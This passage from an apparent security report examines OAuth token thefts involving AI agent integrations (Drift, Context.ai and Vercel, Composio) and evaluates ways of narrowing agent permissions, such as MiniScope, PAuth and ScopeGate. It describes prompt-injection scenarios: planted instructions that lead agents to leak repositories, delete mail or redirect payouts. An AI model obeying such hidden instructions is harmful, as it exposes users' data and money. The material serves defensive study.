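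The same fix is harder for someone who uses one agent for both public and private code, because that work needs all three. GitHub's classic `repo` scope can't be limited to particular repositories, so the person would need a different kind of token or a rule outside OAuth, such as a limit of one repository per session. A read-only GitHub token would also not fully protect them if the agent could send mail through a second server.

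### Salesloft Drift

Drift, owned by the sales-software company Salesloft, is an AI chatbot for company websites. Customers could connect it to Salesforce, where many companies keep their sales and support records, and to Google Workspace for email.

Google's investigators did not publish the scopes, but *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reproduces some of the attackers' queries, which covered customer accounts, sales opportunities, users and support cases. The tokens could therefore read at least those four kinds of record. Each customer had approved its own connection, but the investigators don't describe the consent screen or say who in each company accepted it.

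According to the law firm McDermott's summary, *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, Salesloft confirmed that intruders had been in its development platform between March and June 2025 and had stolen the tokens. From 8 August to at least 18 August, the thieves exported data from customers' Salesforce systems and searched it for passwords and cloud access keys. Larsen told a reporter that Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organizations (Enterprise Security Tech, *Google Warns of Massive Salesforce Data Heist via Salesloft Drift Integration*). One victim, the security company Zscaler, lost business contact details and the contents of some support cases, according to The Hacker News (2025).

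On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens, and Salesforce removed Drift from its marketplace. By then the thefts had been going on for 12 days. In a notice that day, Salesloft asked customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce but did not mention the stolen tokens (Krebs on Security, 2025). A week later, Google found that on 9 August the thieves had also used tokens from Drift's email integration. It revoked those tokens, switched off the integration and advised all Drift customers to treat any token stored with Drift as compromised.

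Narrower scopes would not have prevented the token theft, but they could have reduced what the thieves got. A chatbot that collects sales leads plausibly needs contacts and customer accounts. Its need for old support cases is less clear, though Drift may have used them to recognize returning customers. If Drift didn't need them, a grant that excluded cases would have protected the contents of Zscaler's support cases and any passwords that other companies' customers had pasted into theirs, but the contact details would still have been stolen.

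The limit on the email tokens did hold. Larsen and colleagues found that the thieves could open only mailboxes whose owners or administrators had specifically connected them to Drift, not the rest of a company's mail. Very few accounts were affected, but that number also depends on how many people used the email feature, so it doesn't measure how much the limit helped.

### Context.ai and Vercel

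Context.ai released its AI Office Suite in June 2025 as a workspace where people could build documents, presentations and spreadsheets with AI agents. The agents could also act in the user's other applications through another company's service, which Context.ai has not named.

SlashID's *Vercel April 2026 Security Incident* (2026), an analysis by a security vendor, states that nobody has disclosed the token's exact scopes. It reasonably infers from the product's purpose that they included Google's scopes for files and documents. It also lists scopes for mail, calendars and the company directory, citing Help Net Security's reporting. But Help Net Security's *Vercel breached via compromised third-party AI tool* names no scopes, so the longer list is weak evidence of what the token allowed.

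In its *Security Update* (2026), Context.ai wrote that at least one employee of Vercel, a company that hosts websites and applications, had signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions. Vercel was not a Context.ai customer. Context.ai added that Vercel's settings appeared to have allowed an employee to grant such broad access. Context.ai had an interest in shifting some of the blame to Vercel, and it did not explain whether "Allow All" was an option on Google's consent screen or in its own product.

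In March 2026, Context.ai found an intruder in its cloud systems. It later concluded that the intruder had probably also taken users' OAuth tokens and had used one to get into Vercel's Google Workspace. According to Vercel (2026), the intruder took over an employee's Google account, used it to get into the employee's Vercel account, and from there reached customers' environment variables, which are settings that developers store for their software and often include passwords and API keys. The intruder could read only the variables that customers had not marked as "sensitive". Vercel first identified a limited group of affected customers and later added a small number of accounts.

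Context.ai had closed the affected cloud environment and withdrawn the product in March, but a copied token works until it expires or somebody revokes it, even if the company it came from has shut down its server. Context.ai learned of the probable token theft only in April, partly from Vercel. Vercel then published the app's identifier so that other organizations could find and remove the app, and warned that the compromise might affect hundreds of users. Neither company gave a date on which anyone revoked the stolen token. Vercel closed the incident on 16 October 2026.

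How Context.ai lost the tokens is also uncertain. Hudson Rock, which tracks stolen credentials, found that malware had taken passwords from a Context.ai employee's computer in February. Trend Micro (2026) treats that infection as the start of the intrusion, while Wiz's *Context.ai OAuth Token Compromise* (2026) calls the link unconfirmed. Either way, the scopes did not cause the loss. Arcade (2026), which sells authorization software for agents, blames storing long-lived tokens with broad scopes in one place, and notes that the case did not involve a misled model or a flaw in MCP.

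How much a narrower grant would have helped depends on how the attacker got from the token to control of the employee's account, which neither company has explained. A token for reading files or mail doesn't normally let its holder sign in as the user, so the attacker must have found or done something with it that made this possible. If the attacker used a message in the employee's mailbox, a grant without mail access would have prevented everything that followed. If the attacker used a password in a shared document, only a grant limited to the suite's own documents would have helped. Either grant would have been enough for a tool that writes presentations, unless the employee wanted its agents to work in other applications. On the available evidence, a narrower grant would probably have prevented much of the harm to Vercel, but this is the least certain estimate of the three.

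Vercel's administrators could also have broken the attack chain by blocking employees from connecting unapproved apps, and customers could have done so by marking their secrets as sensitive.

### Composio

Companies that build AI agents use Composio's ready-made connections to other services so that they don't have to manage each connection themselves. When someone connects GitHub in such a company's product, Composio may hold the token, even if the user has never heard of Composio.

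On 21 May 2026, Composio disclosed that an intruder had gained access to some of its internal systems. Metorial's *Composio Security Incident* (2026) reports that the breach affected more than 5,000 GitHub connections. Hyperagent, an agent company, reported in its own *Composio Security Incident* (2026) that the breach reached a small number of its customers' GitHub tokens. Material Security, a security vendor, notes that GitHub tokens can allow someone to read and change private code and the systems that build and release it, depending on the tokens' scopes. It also reports that Composio had not disclosed what data the intruder obtained with the tokens.

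To end the access, Composio (2026) used the services' public revocation endpoints to revoke the credentials it knew had leaked. It also deleted every API key created before the late evening of 22 May. OAuth grants were easier to cancel than connections that relied on API keys. Material Security reports that Composio could not revoke the latter, so their owners had to go to each service themselves.

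According to Hatz AI's *Composio Tool Deprecation*, Composio first indicated that Hatz was unaffected, then late on 23 May recommended that all users replace their keys and reset every connected account. Hatz switched off its Composio connections and revoked what it could.

Composio also changed its software so that looking up a connected account no longer returns the full token, even for customers who had turned masking off. This leaves fewer places from which someone can copy a token, whatever its scopes. Nobody outside Composio can estimate how much harm narrower scopes would have prevented without knowing what the intruder did. A token that could only read one repository would have limited the possible loss, but the actual loss may have been small anyway.

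### Two later thefts

In a similar theft in June 2026, an intruder collected Salesforce access and refresh tokens from Klue, which makes the Battlecards app for sales teams. Klue's *CrowdStrike Investigation Summary* (2026) dates the intrusion to 11 June and Salesforce's warning to 12 June. Klue revoked the affected tokens, and Salesforce disabled the app (VPN Central, *Salesforce Disables Klue Battlecards App After OAuth Token Abuse*). The thieves had about a day before the warning, compared with 12 days before Drift's tokens were revoked. Quick detection limits how much a thief can copy, even when the scopes are broad. The available accounts don't tie the theft to an AI agent, so the case is useful only as a comparison.

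In October, the coding-agent company OpenCode confirmed a breach that may have exposed customers' stored keys for AI models. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google* (2026), the breach affected 1.4% of users of OpenCode's Console service. The stored keys were API keys, not OAuth permissions, so this report's comparison doesn't include the case.

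### Sorting the cases by cause

The table lists the event that started each incident separately from the effect of the grant, because the cause of an incident can differ from the reason for its size.

| Case | What started it | Was the grant broader than needed? | Harm that a narrower grant would have prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub demonstration | An agent followed planted instructions, using access its user had approved | Yes, for the task | All of it |
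| Salesloft Drift | Theft of stored tokens | Perhaps, for support cases | Possibly the loss of support cases, but not of contact details |
| Context.ai and Vercel | Theft of stored tokens | Probably | Probably much of the harm to Vercel |
| Composio | Theft of stored tokens | Unknown | No basis for an estimate |

The GitHub demonstration is the clearest example of a user approving access that the task did not need. The Vercel case is partly similar because an employee gave a document tool broad access, but that access might never have caused harm without the theft. Any grant held by Drift or Composio would have been exposed to theft, and its scopes could affect only how much was lost.

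No account of a confirmed case reports that a tool requested a scope missing from its documentation. This is weak evidence that undocumented scopes are harmless, because nobody has published the lists needed to check. For Drift and Context.ai, the main reports include neither the requested scopes (R) nor the documented scopes (D), so an outsider can't compare them.

Harm caused by one tool server's excess permissions is unlikely to become public. A company that loses thousands of tokens has to warn its customers, and their security teams start looking. If a single mail server requests an extra scope and its agent deletes the wrong message, the upstream service records an authorized call, and the user may blame the model. The 700 organizations in the Drift token theft were all exposed through one company's failure, so they count as one incident in any estimate of how often such thefts happen.

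Some of the missing evidence probably still exists in Google Workspace logs. According to Wiz, the log entry for each authorization lists its scopes. Any organization whose staff connected Context.ai's suite could, if it kept its logs, compare those scopes with what the product's documentation said at the time.

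## Tests of ways to narrow a grant

A narrower grant would have reduced the harm in at least some of these incidents, but someone has to work out how narrow it can be, and a program has to enforce the limit. Developers and researchers have proposed setting the limit for each tool, task, call or minute of access. They have tested these proposals mostly on invented tasks, and have not tested some of them at all.

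### Scopes for individual tools

WunderGraph's first MCP server gave every connected agent access to every tool, so a read-only analytics assistant had the same access as an administrator's agent. Soormally describes the replacement in *Per-Tool OAuth Scopes for MCP, Derived from Your Schema*. Each tool runs an operation in GraphQL, a language for querying data, and the company's data schema can list the scopes that each field requires. When the server starts, it finds the fields that each operation touches and combines their requirements, so nobody has to declare a tool's scopes by hand. A field with no listed scopes adds no requirement, so a tool's scopes can be incomplete if the schema is.

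Suppose a tool reads two fields. One requires `read:fact` or `read:all`, and the other requires either `read:all` or both `read:employee` and `read:private`. Four groups of scopes would satisfy both. If a token covers none of these groups, the server counts the scopes missing from each, picks the group with the fewest and names the whole group in its scope challenge. If groups tie, the server picks the first one on the list.

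| Group of scopes | Missing from a token with `read:employee` and `read:private` | Missing from a token with none of them |
|---|---|---|
| `read:fact`, `read:employee`, `read:private` | 1 | 3 |
| `read:fact`, `read:all` | 2 | 2 |
| `read:all`, `read:employee`, `read:private` | 1 | 3 |
| `read:all` | 1 | 1 |

In the first case, which Soormally gives, the server sensibly asks the client to add `read:fact`. In the second case, the same rule selects `read:all`, which appears from its name to be the broadest of the four scopes. The rule counts scope names without comparing what they allow, so a client that starts with no scopes gets the largest grant. Under MCP's July 2026 rules, the client would then include `read:all` in its later requests too.

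Soormally does not measure how much narrower tokens became. The main drawback is that clients have to support the approach. According to WunderGraph, as of April 2026 most MCP clients, including Claude Code, did not support step-up authorization after a server refused a request for insufficient scope. Its suggested workarounds include naming every required scope in the first refusal and registering the client in advance with all of them, but both bring back the broad grant. The charter of the Model Context Protocol's authorization group still lists as a discussion topic whether servers should advertise per-tool scopes.

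### MiniScope's hierarchy and solver

MiniScope, designed by Zhu and colleagues, is a layer between an agent and the user's accounts that works with the scopes an upstream service already publishes. It uses the list of scopes that each API method accepts to work out which methods each scope allows. If a scope allows all of another's methods and more, MiniScope places it above the other in a hierarchy. Zhu and colleagues also used MiniScope's solver to audit connectors in ChatGPT and Claude.

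MiniScope arranges Google Calendar's 17 scopes in a hierarchy five levels high. It places the scope for reading public events above the general scope for reading events because the public scope works with more API methods. MiniScope therefore treats the general scope as the smaller grant, although that scope's name doesn't limit it to public events. This is a weakness of ranking scopes by their method lists, which don't record whose data a scope can reach.

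The agent submits a plan, which is a list of the API calls it intends to make. The solver then looks for the cheapest set of scopes that covers them all. For each scope s, let x(s) be 1 if the grant includes it and 0 if not. With M(s) as the set of methods that s allows, the problem is

minimize Σ |M(s)| · x(s), over all scopes s

subject to Σ x(s) ≥ 1, over the scopes s that allow e, for every call e in the plan

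This is an integer program, an optimization problem whose variables must be whole numbers. The program weights each scope by the number of methods it allows. An invented calendar service shows how it works.

| Scope | Operations it allows | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| `times.read` | check free times, list holidays, list time zones | 3 |
| `events.edit` | check free times, create event, move event, delete event | 4 |
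| `calendar.all` | all of the above, share calendar | 7 |

An agent has to check free times and create an event. Any of the three scopes covers the first call, but only `events.edit` and `calendar.all` cover the second. The lowest-weight solution is `events.edit` alone, with a weight of 4. Picking the narrowest scope for each call would grant both `times.read` and `events.edit`, and the agent could also list holidays and time zones. Picking scopes call by call is unreliable in practice because 24 of Google Calendar's 37 methods can be reached through more than one branch of the hierarchy.

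The solver doesn't always choose the scopes that allow the fewest operations. If the agent has to list holidays and create an event, it needs either `calendar.all` or the other two scopes together. Both options score 7, so the solver could return either. But the pair allows only six different operations, because both of its scopes allow checking free times, and it doesn't allow sharing the calendar. Zhu and colleagues note that developers can substitute another scoring measure.

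Enforcement then has four steps.

1. The solver compares the scopes that the plan needs with those the user has already approved.
2. If any are missing, MiniScope shows the user the service's description of each and offers "Always allow", "Allow once", "Allow this session" or "Don't allow".
3. The agent receives a session token that works only with MiniScope.
4. MiniScope checks every call against the approved permissions. If a call passes, MiniScope forwards it with the user's real credentials.

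MiniScope drops permissions approved for one session when that session ends, whereas an MCP client that follows the step-up rules only adds to the permissions it requests. MiniScope keeps the upstream token in its credential store, so the agent never holds it, but anyone who broke into the store would.

In one example, a user asks an agent to reply to an email that contains a hidden instruction to delete the email afterwards. The agent's first plan needs only read access. Its revised plan includes deletion, so the user sees a request for much wider access and can refuse it. But if the user had already approved sending mail, a hidden instruction to send a message to someone else would not trigger a prompt, because the same scope covers it.

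### How MiniScope performed

Zhu and colleagues used language models to generate requests for ten real services, including Gmail, Slack and Zoom. They then gave other models each plan and the table of methods and scopes, and asked for the smallest set of scopes that would suffice. The right answer was the set that a solver ranked best by its own measure. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the solver in 70–83% of cases, and two open models did so in 20–34%. The scopes that the three proprietary models chose allowed, on average, 1.03 to 1.49 times as many methods as the solver's, depending on the model and the type of task.

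These models did much worse than the ones Xu tested, probably because they had to assemble each grant themselves instead of choosing from a short list. They did best on services such as Dropbox, where most methods belong to one scope, and had more trouble with Google's overlapping scopes.

MiniScope added 1–6% to the time a request took, or 1–7% according to the paper's introduction. For tasks across several services, requests took an average of 5.23 seconds with MiniScope, 4.91 seconds without it, and 20.50 seconds when GPT-5 chose the permissions. Using GPT-5 also added an estimated $0.063 per request. These times exclude waiting for the user to answer a prompt.

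To estimate how often users would have to answer permission prompts, the researchers simulated three months of Gmail use with several types of user. Between 18% and 60% of requests needed approval, depending on the type of user. Someone who makes ten requests a day would therefore see about two to six prompts. For the simulated user played by a language model, asking about each API method separately led to four times as many prompts. That user could grant permanent or one-time access but couldn't refuse, so the simulation can't show whether people would catch a bad request.

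### Transfers, but not $100 to Bob

Even a perfect solver can only choose from the scopes that exist, and a scope for making transfers can't specify the amount or the recipient. *Beyond OAuth* argues that adding finer scopes can't fix this. A bank would need a scope for every combination of amount and recipient, and it couldn't write one in advance for an amount that is known only once the task is under way, such as "a quarter of my Citi balance".

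*OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (RFC 9396), by Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, describes a partial solution within OAuth. A client can send a structured description called `authorization_details` instead of a scope or alongside one. In the RFC's example, the description specifies a payment of €123.50 to Merchant A and gives the merchant's account number. The authorization server asks the user to approve those details, and the bank's payment service helps enforce them.

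Rich Authorization Requests would give an auditor better evidence of the consented scopes (C) and granted scopes (G), because the consent screen must present everything requested, including any ordinary scopes, and the token response must report the details granted. Comparing requests is harder. A description that lists reading and writing as actions and contacts and photos as data covers all four combinations, so a client that wants only to read contacts and write photos has to send two descriptions. Each service also defines its own fields, and Lodderstedt and colleagues acknowledge that there is no standard way to compare two arbitrary requests. The footprint test still applies, but somebody has to work out the comparison rules for each service.

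The standard also doesn't tell a client how to find out what a service's descriptions should contain, which matters especially for general-purpose MCP clients. *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026), a draft from June, proposes a way to publish this information and an error message for requests with too little detail. The MCP group also lists Rich Authorization Requests as a topic for discussion.

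*Beyond OAuth* also objects that every value must be known when the user approves the request, so a multi-step task would need a new approval whenever a later amount depended on an earlier result.

### PAuth: the task as the permission

*Beyond OAuth* proposes PAuth, a system that treats the user's written task as the authorization. For example, the task might be to pay a quarter of a Citi credit card balance from a Chase account if the balance is over $1,000.

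1. The user signs the text of the task, and both banks receive it.
2. At each bank, a language model translates the text into a short program. Ordinary code then extracts from that program the call the bank should expect. Chase expects a transfer to Citi of one quarter of the balance, on condition that the balance exceeds $1,000.
3. The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi replies with $1,200 and signs a record of the value and the call that produced it.
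4. The agent asks Chase to transfer $300 and attaches Citi's record.
5. Chase checks the signature, the condition and the arithmetic, then makes the transfer.

If the agent asks for $301 or names another recipient, Chase asks the user about that transfer. This is similar to the task-matched credentials in Hagverdiyev's paired replay, except that PAuth derives the limits from the user's words instead of having a researcher write them.

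The researchers tested PAuth on 100 tasks in banking, shopping, travel, Slack and office work, most of them adapted from AgentDojo. They also constructed 634 calls that departed from the tasks, for example by changing a recipient, using an unneeded tool or skipping a condition. PAuth stopped all 634, meaning it would ask the user about each one. It let all 100 tasks run without asking the user when their descriptions were complete, and 71 when they kept AgentDojo's original wording.

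The other 29 tasks left something open or referred to information stored elsewhere. One task was to add a new colleague to "the necessary channels" on Slack, and the researchers replaced that phrase with the names of two channels. Real requests are often closer to the original wording. If a user tells an agent to forward anything urgent to an assistant, no server can determine in advance which messages will count as urgent, so PAuth would probably have to ask about each one.

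Each server has to do its own translation, which cost between $0.002 and $0.038 per task, depending on the model. Each server also reads the whole task, including parts that concern other companies. Adoption is a larger obstacle, because a server that doesn't run PAuth performs none of its checks. A company can put a trusted proxy in front of such a server, but the proxy then holds ordinary OAuth tokens.

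### Checking the values in each call

A less ambitious approach keeps the token unchanged and checks the values the model puts into each call. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, examined the public code of three toolkits for building agents: LangChain with LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. All three let developers limit which tools an agent has, but by default none checks whether the agent may use a tool with the values the model supplied. Developers can add that check themselves.

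In a demonstration with LangChain and a simulated payment service, a model generated a request to change a merchant's payout account to an attacker's. The request was well formed and the tool was available, so the software made the change.

Mellafe Zuvic's program, ScopeGate, sits between the model and the tools and applies fixed rules. It refuses a call if the tool isn't on the operator's list, if a restricted value such as an account number isn't on an approved list, or if a payment exceeds a ceiling. Some actions also need a key that prevents the same request from running twice. ScopeGate also refuses a call if any error occurs. The model can't edit the rules, so a hidden instruction can change which account the model requests but not which accounts are approved.

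ScopeGate blocked the payout change and 48 crafted attempts to get around its rules. In another test, a model had 40 tries and saw the reasons for each refusal. It made 29 unauthorized requests, all of which failed. An earlier version of ScopeGate had let through a payment whose amount was "not a number", because the comparison with the ceiling didn't catch it.

There is little evidence on how often ScopeGate refuses legitimate calls. It allowed all ten in the main control test, but a program that wrongly refused a quarter of legitimate calls would still allow all ten about 6% of the time. The test also had only one approved account, and a business that pays new suppliers every week would have to keep updating its list of approved accounts.

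Standards for this kind of check are at an early stage. A draft from the OpenID Foundation (2026) lists what authorizing MCP tool calls requires beyond OAuth: verifying both the agent and its user for each call, identifying the resources involved, and capturing details such as the tool's inputs. The foundation's working group adopted the draft in June, along with another for actions that need someone's approval first. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) reviewed 89 sources in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* and named two main gaps: enforcement at the moment of the call, and limits on the combined effect of many individually permitted actions.

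### Permissions that expire and cost something

Elastic least privilege, which Parkinson and colleagues proposed in October 2026, addresses that second gap. An agent starts with a small baseline of permissions and can borrow more within limits its owner has set. Each borrowed permission expires, and holding it uses up a budget that refills slowly. The agent can see how much budget a permission uses and return it early to save some.

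In the paper's example, reading has a weight of 1 and writing 3. The system also forbids any session from combining untrusted input, private data and a way to send data out. Leaving aside a surcharge for repeated requests, the cost per minute is

cost = (sum of the weights) / (1 − φ)

where φ is the fraction of the forbidden combination that the session already has. A session that has read public issues has one element of the three, so borrowing read access to the code of the same public repository costs 1 ÷ (2/3) = 1.5 units a minute. Write access adds a second element, a way to publish data, and the two permissions together then cost 4 ÷ (1/3) = 12 units a minute. The system refuses a request that would add the third, whatever the budget.

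Parkinson and colleagues ran a short simulation with these numbers. An agent that read the code first, then borrowed write access for six minutes, used 93 units to fix a failing build. Borrowing both permissions for 20 minutes at the start would have used 240. In another scenario, a hidden instruction told the agent to collect private code and publish it. The agent got read access to eight private repositories, for 11 to 18 minutes each, before the budget ran out. It could not publish anything because the session already had the other two elements.

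The researchers chose the numbers to illustrate the model and ran no experiment with real agents. Eight repositories is a lot to expose. Copying data can take seconds, so an expiry time gives little protection if the agent has another way to send the data out. The ban on the full combination would also stop legitimate work, such as moving private code to a public repository, unless the owner approved an exception. An attacker could block other work by making the agent use up its budget.

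It is also unclear whether agents would respond to the costs, because privilege labels had a mixed effect in the repeat of ToolPrivBench. The expiry times and the ban on combinations work without the agent's cooperation, but only if every credential passes through the system that issues the loans.

### Prompts, refusals and dependence on others

| Approach | Extra prompts | Legitimate calls stopped | Main dependence |
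|---|---|---|---|
| Per-tool scopes from a schema | One for each step-up | Calls from clients that can't request more scopes | Scopes listed in the schema |
| MiniScope | 18–60% of simulated requests | Not measured | The upstream service's list of scopes |
| Rich Authorization Requests | Possibly one per step, if later values depend on earlier results | Not measured | Services that define the details they accept |
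| PAuth | None for fully described tasks; 29 of 100 tasks with the original wording | The user decides each case | Servers that run the check |
| ScopeGate | None, because it refuses without asking | None of 10 tested | Rules that the operator maintains |
| Elastic least privilege | Not tested | Not tested | Control over every credential |

The figures come from different tasks, so they don't rank the approaches, but they do suggest where each one fits. ScopeGate's fixed rules suit narrow, repetitive work, such as refunds below a set amount, where an operator can list the permitted values. PAuth suits tasks that a user can describe completely, so it fits a payment better than sorting an inbox. MiniScope is the easiest to apply to existing services because it needs no changes from them, but it can't offer a scope that the service doesn't have, so an agent that only searches and reads mail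 would still get every method in `gmail.readonly`. MiniScope could check individual methods instead, but this would mean more prompts.

### Finding an undocumented scope or limiting its use

None of these systems reads a README, so a reviewer still has to supply the documented scopes (D). Some produce another list to compare with the request. MiniScope's solver estimates the needed scopes (N), but it requires a mapping from each tool to the API methods it calls. Zhu and colleagues maintained that mapping themselves for their tests. Someone who built the mapping from the README of the invented Example Mail server would have missed the contacts lookup.

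WunderGraph's server reports the scopes each tool requires, so a reviewer can combine them and check the token for extras. This check covers only the authorization between the AI application and the server. Rich Authorization Requests would add detail to the consent screen, where an attentive user might notice a permission missing from the documentation. Elastic least privilege includes a periodic review that proposes removing baseline permissions the agent hasn't used. That could expose an unneeded scope, but only after the agent had held it for some time.

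PAuth and ScopeGate limit how an agent uses a grant but do not narrow the grant itself. They check the agent's calls, so they would have no effect on a permission that no tool uses, such as Example Mail's power to delete messages. Anyone who stole the server's Google token could still use that permission.
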